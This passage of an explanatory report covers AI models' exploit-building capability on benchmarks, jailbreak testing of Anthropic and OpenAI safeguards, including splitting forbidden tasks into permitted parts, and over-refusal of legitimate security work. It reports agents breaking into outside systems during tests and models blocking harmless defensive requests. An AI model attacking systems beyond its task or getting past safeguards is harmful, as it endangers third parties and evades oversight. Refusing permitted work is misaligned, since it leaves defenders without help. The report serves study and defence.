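Accounts of who ran these tests differ somewhat. Lee and Brumley write that Anthropic supplied credits and was not involved in the measurements. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that the company ran all the Claude models and gave the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. Automatic grading leaves less room for bias than human scoring would, but Mythos Preview was not public, so most outsiders could not repeat its runs.

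One of Mythos Preview's exploits is hard to explain by memory of published work. Earlier exploits for the same flaw worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed a more reliable approach with the person who wrote the original exploit, and both had dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview implemented this approach, and Lee knew of no public description it could have copied.

### ExploitGym, with and without defences

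ExploitGym starts with what CyberGym asks agents to produce, an input that triggers a known flaw. Wang and colleagues also give the agent the source code, the compiled program and a description of the flaw, but not the patch. The test covers 520 flaws in ordinary programs, most of them from CyberGym's collection, along with 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running code with privileges it should not have. Another AI agent then checks the record of the run to confirm that the exploit used the assigned flaw. Each agent had one two-hour attempt per flaw. The standard defences and the AI companies' safeguards were turned off.

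Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%). GPT-5.4 exploited 54, and no other model exploited more than 15. Mythos Preview did better on ordinary programs and V8, but GPT-5.5 exploited 22 kernel flaws while Mythos Preview exploited 12. Both models exploited 91 of the same flaws, but only Mythos Preview exploited another 56 and only GPT-5.5 exploited another 26. Somebody with access to both models could therefore exploit more flaws than with either one alone.

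Mythos Preview retrieved the secret 226 times and GPT-5.5 did so 210 times, but neither model got credit for every retrieval. In the uncredited cases, the model had used a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually the agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Occasionally it decided that the assigned flaw was unusable and searched the program for new ones. A model asked to exploit one flaw may therefore discover another, even though the ExploitGym task does not require it.

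Wang and colleagues checked the judging agents against human experts on 58 runs. The agent using GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts every time, while the one using Claude Opus 4.6 twice wrongly accepted an exploit that had used a different flaw. Only a Claude judge scored Mythos Preview's runs, so its count of 157 may be slightly too high.

The researchers next switched on the standard defences and reran the cases in which each model had succeeded. Mythos Preview still exploited 45 of the 157 flaws it had exploited before, GPT-5.5 exploited 21 of 120, and GPT-5.4 exploited 3 of 54. The other models exploited none. The defences blocked most exploits and widened the relative gap between models. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 with defences off, and more than twice as many with them on. The difference was largest on V8, where Mythos Preview still succeeded in 17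 of 38 cases and GPT-5.5 in only 3 of 27.

The defences also make each exploit more expensive. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per case, or about $31,000 for the whole set. That is roughly $260 for each of its 120 exploits, but nearly $1,500 for each of the 21 that survived, not counting the cost of the second run.

With V8's sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 18 of 41 V8 flaws (44%) in ExploitBench and 17 of 185 (9%) in ExploitGym. ExploitBench allows three attempts and supplies the patch. It also takes its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, whereas ExploitGym includes many crashes found by automated tools that may not be exploitable. Both percentages depend heavily on which flaws the researchers chose, so neither is an estimate of the share of V8 flaws a model could exploit in general.

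Nobody knows how many of ExploitGym's 898 flaws are exploitable, so when a model fails, the cause may be the flaw itself, the time limit, a refusal or a bad guess. GPT-5.4 refused to continue in 36 cases, although the companies had removed the separate filters. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the flaw unexploitable. Such judgements can be wrong. In one case, GPT-5.4 started from an input that crashed only a special version of V8 built for finding errors, and produced a harmless error message on the normal version. GPT-5.4 turned the same flaw into code execution, though its exploit failed once the defences were on.

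Extra time helps some models much more than others. Wang and colleagues raised the time limit for two models from two hours per flaw to six. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped making progress after about half an hour, with roughly 15 exploits, while Mythos Preview was still adding new ones when the six hours ended. A short test can therefore rank weak models fairly accurately but underrate a strong one.

### Starting from a patch

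Attackers who work from a patch have neither the finder's description of the flaw nor an input that causes a crash. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested this situation on Firefox and Windows in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They all work at Anthropic and tested only Claude models, with safeguards off.

For Firefox, the researchers chose 18 security patches to the browser's JavaScript engine. Each model received the code change, the affected component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and compiled copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access, and they removed any test Mozilla had published with the fix, because such tests can show how to trigger the flaw. A proof of concept counted if it crashed the old version but not the new one. An exploit had to read a random secret from a file that JavaScript should not be able to reach, and it also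 had to work only on the old version. Each model had three attempts at each stage, with a limit of three million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt.

Mythos Preview crashed the old version for 14 of the 18 patches and built exploits for 8. Opus 4.8, then the best public Claude model, crashed it for 11 and built exploits for 2. Mythos Preview's quickest crash took about 12 minutes, and 13 of the 14 took less than 40. Its first exploit took just under an hour and its eighth about 12 hours, including the time to produce the crash. These times are from the fastest successful attempt for each flaw, so an attacker would have to run many attempts at once to match them. Users waited much longer for the fixes, with a median of 19 days between a fix appearing in Mozilla's public code and its release.

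The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine on its own. In the full browser, an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox around each web page. An earlier Anthropic test also left out that sandbox, according to a summary called *Firefox 147*. That earlier test grew out of work with Mozilla in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts.

Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. The model received compiled versions of the kernel from before and after each patch, an automatic reconstruction of the old code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's public notice. It worked on a live Windows machine as a user with few privileges. To succeed, it had to take full control of the machine, and the researchers repeated each success on a fresh copy. All 21 flaws dated from January and February 2026, after every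 model's training data ended, so the models could not have memorised published exploits for them.

Mythos Preview crashed the machine with 18 of the 21 flaws and took full control of it with 8. Opus 4.8 produced 15 crashes and no exploits. It came close in several attempts, gaining the separate abilities to read and write protected memory, but could not combine them into an attack. Mythos Preview's 18 crashes cost about $2,200 in total, or $120 each, while its 8 exploits cost $15,700, or nearly $2,000 each.

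Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced a proof of concept for 13 of those 14, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that such ratings may need to change. But most of these proofs of concept demonstrate crashes, while Microsoft's ratings are about exploitation. Mythos Preview took full control of the machine with a flaw in the "unlikely" group, which is stronger evidence that the ratings may need to change.

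The study concludes that one person could now turn a month's patches into working exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and without special expertise. This goes somewhat further than the results support. The Firefox exploits took up to 12 hours, the Windows ones cost $15,700, and specialists at Anthropic built the model's test system. The researchers did not test whether a beginner could have set it up. Still, they deliberately kept the tools for Windows simple, and the model built the exploits without human help.

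### How many crashes became exploits

The next table compares the stages across these tests and CyberBinGym, the test from earlier in 2026 on compiled programs. The crash column for ExploitBench also includes other kinds of failure.

| Test | Model | Flaws | Crashes | Exploits | Share of crashes that became exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 18 | 49% |
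| ExploitBench | GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| Firefox patches | Mythos Preview | 18 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| Firefox patches | Opus 4.8 | 18 | 11 | 2 | 18% |
| Windows patches | Mythos Preview | 21 | 18 | 8 | 44% |
| Windows patches | Opus 4.8 | 21 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| CyberBinGym | GPT-5.6 | 100 | 88 | 20 | 23% |
| CyberBinGym | Opus 5 | 100 | 85 | 6 | 7% |

Mythos Preview turned about half of its crashes into exploits on each of three quite different targets. The rates were 44%, 49% and 57%, but there were too few flaws for the differences to mean much. On the Firefox and Windows patches, Opus 4.8 produced about four-fifths as many crashes as Mythos Preview, but only a quarter as many exploits on Firefox and none on Windows. Counting only crashes would have made the two models look similar.

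Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 also differed in reliability. Xiao and colleagues ran 50 more attempts per Firefox flaw, asking only for a crash. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt for 7 of the 18 flaws, and Opus 4.8 did so for one. The usual count doesn't show this difference because it treats a flaw as solved if any attempt works.

Opus 5 fits the same pattern. It is strong at finding flaws but relatively weak at exploiting them, so the two abilities can improve at different rates, at least for a while.

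### GPT-6 Astra's scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published these scores in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The models ran without their production safeguards. The last column covers a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Newer V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
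| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

The ExploitBench percentages include partial credit, so they are not the share of flaws exploited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that a model gets full credit for a flaw if it runs its own code in any of five attempts. Otherwise it gets one-sixteenth of the credit for each capability it has shown. A model could score well above zero without exploiting anything, but Astra's score of 100% means it ran its own code in all 41 cases. Four months earlier, Mythos Preview had done so in 18, with three attempts per flaw.

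OpenAI doubts that the perfect score reflects skill alone, because the flaws are old and Astra had probably seen some of them in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different V8 flaw from about the same time and used it to run its code. The assigned flaw was the one for which Mythos Preview had found its unusually reliable exploit.

This case also shows a weakness in ExploitBench's design. The graders check that the model ran its own code, but not that it used the assigned flaw, and an old version of V8 contains other flaws that later became public. ExploitGym uses a judging agent to catch such substitutions. Lee and Brumley chose automatic checks because an AI judge can make mistakes, which was reasonable for most capabilities. But the top score becomes harder to interpret as models memorise more old flaws.

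OpenAI built the newer set to avoid this problem. All its flaws became public after Astra's training data ended, and they affect 13 stable releases of Chrome. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memorisation probably explains only part of the drop. Some of the new flaws may not be exploitable under the test's conditions, while ExploitBench's older flaws came from a list of exploits. The 300-turn limit also held Sol back, and its score rose to 11.5% when OpenAI loosened the limits. Astra's score is still more than three times that, on flaws that neither model is likely to have memorised.

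Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws during this test and used them in its attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company was reporting both to the maintainers. OpenAI adds that the published results come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, not the default version. At launch, the default version refused to write any proof-of-concept exploits.

The ExploitGym scores are hard to compare with those from May because OpenAI used a revised version with 869 flaws, kept the agents offline, and removed the time limit for its own models. Astra's 42.4% is about 368 exploits, compared with 157 for Mythos Preview in two hours, but the extra time may explain some of the increase. Neowin reports 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol's 30.3%. OpenAI had specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber for security work, and the set-up may also have differed.

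Keeping agents offline had also become necessary to protect outside systems. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI later set traps around the hardest tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of the assigned program. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in about half of the runs without its safeguards, and Astra did so in none. Behaviour like Sol's can also spoil the measurement, because an agent that steals the answer has not exploited the assigned flaw.

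Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have come out since, so the September scores are best read as a lower limit on what models can do now.

### Flaws that nobody supplied

OpenAI ran several tests of whether Astra could find flaws as well as exploit them, as a real attacker who knew of none would have to. One of them, Sandbox Bench, is an internal test with 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems. The company supplied the source code but did not identify the flaws, all but one of which were unknown to the software's makers. Astra broke into 10 of the 22 targets, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one.

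OpenAI's experts also gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, and told it to find and exploit new flaws. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents and search the web. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also took Astra no more than 12 hours to get from an ordinary account to full control of the system through the kernel.

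Irregular, an outside security company that tests AI models, reached a more cautious conclusion. It gave Astra 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Irregular says the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

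OpenAI's two attacks show that Astra can sometimes defeat strong defences, given enough time and many agents, but two successes on targets that OpenAI chose cannot establish a success rate. Irregular's larger set gives a better idea of how often Astra succeeds, though one evaluator's "fully hardened" may be stricter than another's "hardened".

Neither OpenAI's experts nor the V8 tests measured how well an exploit would work in a real campaign. Lee and Brumley deliberately left out weaponization, including whether an exploit still works on an unfamiliar version of the target or escapes detection. Irregular tested evasion separately, and Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's large improvement in building exploits therefore came without a noticeable improvement in hiding them.

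## What safeguards stop and whom they hinder

Most of the exploit tests above ran with safeguards off, so they show what a model can do when nothing blocks the user. The public gets these models with safeguards on, and a rule against writing exploits protects people only as far as the safeguards enforce it. Testers have bypassed both Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, usually with a lot of effort. The safeguards have also blocked many people doing harmless work.

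### How the layers work

Both companies train their models to refuse harmful requests and add other systems in case the training fails. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 describes a two-stage classifier. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. If the probe flags something, a separate AI model examines the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterwards.

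OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra work similarly. In higher-risk cases, they can pause an answer partway through for a second check of whether it is harmful. OpenAI reviews accounts that reach a certain level of risk, and can apply stricter refusals to them or close them.

Fable 5 usually passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8, so users with harmless questions still get some help, while attackers get a much weaker model. In Anthropic's Firefox test, with safeguards off, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the fallback for Fable 5.1 in September. Opus 5, which was already out, scored 52.4% on the same test and would have given attackers much more help.

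When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 undisguised attempts. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model could do some work before being blocked.

### Tests by people trying to get past them

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most forbidden tasks, while a task-specific one works on a single task.

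OpenAI tested Astra's refusals on hacking requests that other AI models had written to get past earlier OpenAI models. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not give the number of requests, but its margins of error (about 3 points for Astra and 5 for Sol) suggest a few hundred. Because the requests targeted earlier models, the gap probably overstates Astra's advantage. But half of them came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, so Astra had not simply learned to recognise one attacker's style.

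These figures cover refusal training alone, without classifiers. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate is for single requests, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and repeated failures make an account easier to notice, but a single-request refusal rate still overstates how safe a model is against a persistent attacker.

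OpenAI looked for jailbreaks of Astra with all its safeguards on. Four private firms found none that both got past OpenAI's policies and left the model's abilities intact. OpenAI's own automated search found some that got Astra to help with exploit development, and the company has since added protections against them. The search had an advantage over real attackers because it had access to Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies.

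Anthropic published more detail about the tests of Fable 5 before its release in June. Some of the testers attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws; later, sometimes several steps of an attack, but no reliable completion of long tasks |
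| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 version | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks, both on simpler tasks |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 version | Five days to adapt an earlier method | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Opus 4.8 version | About 20 hours on ransomware | None |
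| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | None |

The rate of two successes in 100,000 attempts may overstate how strong the safeguards are, because participants could not automate their attacks or return to an earlier point after a block, and many attempts may have been of poor quality. Anthropic says it expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. By that standard, they did well on long tasks but badly on single questions, which the institute's specialists needed only a few hours to get answered.

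Anthropic tested the models with an automated attacker that could go back and try again after a block. The attacker completed 5% of short tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with Opus 4.7. Anthropic had chosen tasks that models like Opus 4.7 could usually do, so Fable 5's low score should mostly reflect its safeguards. The newer safeguards on Opus 4.8 were much less effective.

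After the Amazon researchers' report, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and now runs a programme for researchers to report new ones.

Etay Maor, a vice president at the security company Cato Networks, calls such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades," which seems about right. Safeguards that take experts days to get past will stop most casual attackers, so they are worth having, as partial defences in browsers are. But a developer should expect some determined people to get past any line that only safeguards enforce. This makes limits that remain after a jailbreak, such as Opus 5's weaker training in exploitation, more valuable.

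### Harmless work that gets blocked

Complaints from security researchers became common in April 2026. The technology site PiunikaWeb reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to block exploit development that it had helped with days before. If something earlier in a conversation triggered the safeguards, they could block even a simple follow-up, and the researcher had to start again. Tim Becker, an affected researcher, argued that serious attackers run their own models anyway and would not reveal a valuable exploit to Anthropic. His argument is a good one for attackers whose own models are strong enough, but it does not cover attackers who need a better model.

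The blocks also affected people who were not asking for exploits. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026), a professional red teamer describes asking Claude Code about patterns in new settings for Git, a tool for tracking changes to code. Claude Code told him the request appeared to violate Anthropic's policy.

Fable 5 drew a second wave of complaints in June. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* quotes Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, saying the model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post." Matt Suiche, a security researcher, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards. These are individual reports, and people who get blocked are more likely to post about it than people who don't. But Anthropic itself described the safeguards as "still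 stricter than would be ideal."

The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report made this worse by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By September, Fable 5.1 was blocking significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 then cut blocks on cybersecurity requests again. OpenAI also warned before Astra's release that its checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. In August, it acknowledged that researchers had met persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had built for them. According to OpenAI, that model completed 57.3% of its advanced security requests, compared with 95.0% for its successor.

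The companies' general tests show little sign of these problems. On Anthropic's standard set of sensitive but harmless requests, Fable 5 declined 0.01% through its programming interface and 0.49% in the chat app. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding unnecessary refusals. Both tests cover many subjects, so a model can do well on them while obstructing security work. They may also not count it as a refusal when Opus 4.8 answers instead of the model the user chose.

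When attackers are rare, even a small error rate can mean that most blocks are mistakes. Suppose a model receives 100,000 security requests, 100 of them from attackers. A classifier that catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest will block 1,998 harmless requests, so about 95% of its blocks will be mistakes. Neither company publishes the share of real security requests that come from attackers, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

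### A study of refusals in a defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) measured how often models refused legitimate requests. It analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 291 of the requests (12.2%), counting vague answers that avoided the question as refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, 6.6%. All three date from 2024, so the study cannot show how often today's models refuse. It is more useful for showing which kinds of work refusals hinder.

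| Type of work | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malware | 34.3% |
| Assessing vulnerabilities | 22.7% |
| Responding to a break-in | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

Requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests. Campbell and colleagues describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning, but students probably used such words more often when they asked about attacks, so the words may not explain the whole difference. The percentages also imply that only about one request in twenty contained these words and that nearly nine in ten refusals were of requests without them, so a simple list of suspicious words could not have produced this pattern. In a further test, the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals far better than its vocabulary did.

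Saying that the work was authorised did not reduce refusals. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission or the competition, and 11.6% of the others. When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to remove such statements, the refusal rate for that group fell to 13.7%. Rewriting may have changed more than the statements, but the result suggests that claiming permission made the models more likely to refuse. Campbell and colleagues think this may be because attackers often make false claims of this kind. A model that accepted every such claim would be easy to fool, but honest testers would like a way to show that their claims are true.

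### Why proof-of-concept requests are hard to classify

A classifier that is given only the request cannot tell a maintainer from an intruder when both ask for the same thing. The maintainer of an open-source image library might paste in a function and ask for a file that makes it crash, so that she can check a bug report. An intruder who has found the library on a company's server can copy the same public code and ask the same question.

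Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, argue that models should judge the technical content of a request and give little weight to its stated purpose. They show that three leading models refused one request and complied with another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening words. Under their framework, a model would assess how much of an attack the answer would complete, how much harm that attack could do and how much skill it would otherwise take. The model would also consider how much the answer helps defenders and how often legitimate users need it.

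The framework works well for requests that differ in content. In its example, scanning private code for flaws contributes little to an attack, adding an exploit contributes a lot, and finding targets and running the exploit against them completes the attack. But the maintainer and the intruder ask for the same thing, so both get the same answer under the framework. It can only help a developer decide whether that answer does more good than harm across everyone who asks.

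OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have made opposite decisions. In OpenAI's test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits by default and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Anthropic says its current policy allows Fable 5.1 to write inputs that demonstrate flaws in source code. The two may not be directly comparable, since an "exploit" in OpenAI's test may do more than cause a crash. Still, an unverified maintainer who wants a crashing file seems more likely to get one from Fable 5.1 than from Astra by default. An attacker would probably also get more help from Fable 5.1 with a flaw like Log4Shell.

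### Forbidden tasks in permitted parts

A user can also divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless. The best evidence on this comes from Trajectory Labs' later test of Fable 5.1, which took roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests. The testers never got a complete exploit for a publicly documented flaw from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten cases they divided the work into parts that Anthropic's policy allows. Four of the ten produced a working exploit, but only after a second, weaker model supplied the critical steps.

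Anthropic expects weaker models to get comparable results without Fable's help. That may be true, especially for the one result of the four that involved Log4Shell, but the company reports no test of it, so it is hard to say whether Fable 5.1 made a meaningful difference.

A stricter classifier would be a poor remedy, because each part was the sort of help that maintainers and students ask for. Linder and colleagues accept that developers need controls that cover multiple requests together, as well as checks on each one. There is some evidence that this can work. In tests by 10a Labs, Fable 5's classifiers detected the wider pattern once enough pieces had appeared together. OpenAI gives its monitors more context when it considers an account risky.

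But a developer can only connect the requests it sees. OpenAI's threat model includes users who spread a task over several accounts and products, and a user can also send parts of it to another company or to a model on their own computer. Checking older requests can also cause problems for honest users. Anthropic keeps business customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days, which Maor warns may conflict with the legal duties of some regulated organisations. The researchers in April lost whole sessions because the safeguards took earlier messages into account. A system that considers more of a conversation will catch more divided tasks, but one misunderstood message can then affect everything that follows.

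### Who can get the blocks removed

Both companies mainly offer verification to defenders whose requests are blocked. This clearly reduces refusals, as Astra's rise from 2.4% to 92% shows. But the checks have not always been thorough. Anthropic approved Helton within a few days and told him that ransomware was still off limits, but Opus 4.7 then wrote some for him. Anthropic has since introduced stricter conditions for its higher tiers.

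Verification helps applicants without an organisation least, because few individuals can get the approval that OpenAI's newest models require. OpenAI calls action against accounts "a coarse tool" that may affect valuable defensive work. It offers its access programme as the remedy, but this is of little use to people who cannot join the relevant part of the programme.

Many people whom safeguards interrupt would not think to apply. A volunteer who maintains a small library may not regard debugging as security work, and may never learn why an answer was worse than usual. Automated agents make these interruptions harder to notice. Campbell and colleagues point out that a person can rephrase a refused request, but an agent working alone may fail silently and leave a system exposed. A large company has staff who can spot the failure and an account manager to complain to, but a small project may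 have neither.

AI companies could make this easier by verifying projects as well as people. A maintainer could prove control of a project by adding a verification code from the company to its public repository, much as website owners prove that they control a domain. The company could then allow proofs of concept for that project's code without asking for a security certificate or a registered business. A dishonest maintainer could still misuse the access, and the check would have to reject copies of the project. But the maintainer of the image library could prove control of it, which an intruder with the same code could not easily do.

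## What attackers do with published flaws and with AI

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict exploit development more than any earlier step. How much this restriction protects people depends partly on whether attackers have trouble getting exploits. Records of real attacks suggest that most attackers manage without new exploits. Attackers use a small share of published flaws, often long after publication, and many get in with stolen passwords. But attacks on recently patched flaws rose during 2026, and in a few cases AI helped attackers exploit flaws that nobody had reported.

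### The share of flaws that attackers use

VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws with evidence of real attacks. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counts 495 flaws for which such evidence first appeared in the first half of 2026. That is 1.4% of the number of CVE records published in those six months, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

The 1.4% is the 495 newly attacked flaws divided by the number of new records. The 495 include old flaws that attackers had only just started using, so the percentage is not the share of flaws that attackers will ever use. It fell because the number of new records rose by 45% from the previous half-year, while the number of newly attacked flaws rose by 10%.

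So far, attackers do not seem to favour flaws that AI found. Garrity checked 1,061 such flaws against VulnCheck's list and found that attackers had used 14 of them (1.3%). He considers this close to the overall rate, but the two rates measure different things. The 1.3% covers one group of flaws, and it may well rise because attackers have had little time to use the recent ones.

All these counts depend on who collects the data. A third of the 495 flaws were in systems for managing websites, mostly WordPress plugins. Garrity links the growth in attacked flaws since 2024 to security companies that began giving CVE numbers to many more plugin flaws. VulnCheck also runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys, and attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against them. Only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's better-known list.

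### How long attackers take

The table shows the time between a CVE record's publication and the first known attack. It combines the counts from VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) into four groups.

| First known attack | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days later | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days later | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
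| More than a year later | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, but 61% of the flaws still went more than a month before attackers started using them, almost the same share as in 2025. Garrity also found that roughly 200 flaws in the half-year were attacked within 31 days of publication, in line with 2024 and 2025, although there were far more new flaws.

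An attack before publication does not always involve a zero-day. Garrity (2026) explains in *State of Exploitation 2026* that VulnCheck uses the publication date as a stand-in for when defenders learn about a flaw. Some defenders could have learned earlier, from a vendor's patch or exploit code. In an older study, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that 80% of public exploits came out before the CVE record, and that exploits preceded the record by 23 days on average.

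Other companies report much shorter times because they measure something different. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, says attackers now move from disclosure to exploitation in "days, not weeks." It measures the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on CISA's list, and its report concentrates on severe, newly published flaws. It found that attackers used 146 of these in 2025, up from 71 the year before. VulnCheck's figure is longer partly because it includes flaws that attackers first used after four years or more. Rapid7's figure is more useful to an administrator deciding how fast to patch a severe new flaw, while VulnCheck's is more informative about attackers' habits in general.

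When a long time passes between a flaw's publication and the first known attack, attackers may have had no use for the flaw, or their earliest attacks may have gone unnoticed. The delay doesn't necessarily mean they struggled to write an exploit. In Anthropic's tests, a model turned some patches into exploits within hours, so a lack of skill can no longer explain a delay of several months in attacking similar flaws.

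### Whether published exploits cause attacks

Defenders often treat public exploit code as a warning of attacks. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST publishes, estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Public exploit code is among its most useful predictors.

Even so, attackers don't use most flaws that have exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 48,000 new flaws in 2025 and tracked exploits for 10,480 flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. Attackers used about 420 flaws with 2025 numbers that year, which is at most about 4% of those with exploit code. The share would be higher for working exploits, because some of the AI-generated code did not work.

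Some attackers also work without public exploit code. About a third of the 2025 flaws that VulnCheck linked to ransomware still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026, so the attackers had presumably written their own or bought them privately. More than half of the ransomware flaws first became known because attackers were already using them. Groups that can write exploits or buy them privately gain less from published ones, or from an AI model that writes them, than other groups do.

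EPSS can predict attacks well even if exploit code doesn't cause them. Suppose one new flaw is in an email server that thousands of companies use and another is in an obscure program for editing maps. Researchers are more likely to write an exploit for the email server because so many people need to know whether they are at risk. Attackers are also more likely to attack it because it gives them thousands of targets. The email server's flaw is then likely to have both a public exploit and more attacks, even if no attacker downloads the researchers' code. Simply comparing flaws with and without public exploits therefore overstates how many attacks publication causes.

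Detection adds to the problem because security companies use public exploits to write rules for detecting attacks, so they are more likely to notice an attack on a flaw with a published exploit. An attack that uses a private exploit may never be recorded.

A better study would look at exploits whose publication date did not depend on attackers' interest. Project Zero's deadlines come close, since they depend mainly on when the team reported the flaw. If attacks jumped right after the deadline but not right before it, publication would be a likely cause. The team's decision in November 2026 to stop delaying details after a patch also lets researchers compare similar flaws before and after the change. The main difficulty is the small number of attacks. Project Zero's deadline had covered only about 2,100 flaws by July 2025, so if attackers used 1% of them, there would be about 20 attacks to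 study.

For flaws that are very easy to exploit, individual cases are stronger evidence than the correlation. Attackers began looking for machines with Log4Shell within two hours of its publication, and they probably had no other reason to start that day. But a description of the flaw may have been enough for them, so the effect of also publishing exploit code remains unclear.

### The rise in attacks on patched flaws

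Google's figures extend two months past VulnCheck's and show a faster increase. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) examines disclosures and attacks from January to August. Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026) reports that the group counted 141 exploited flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

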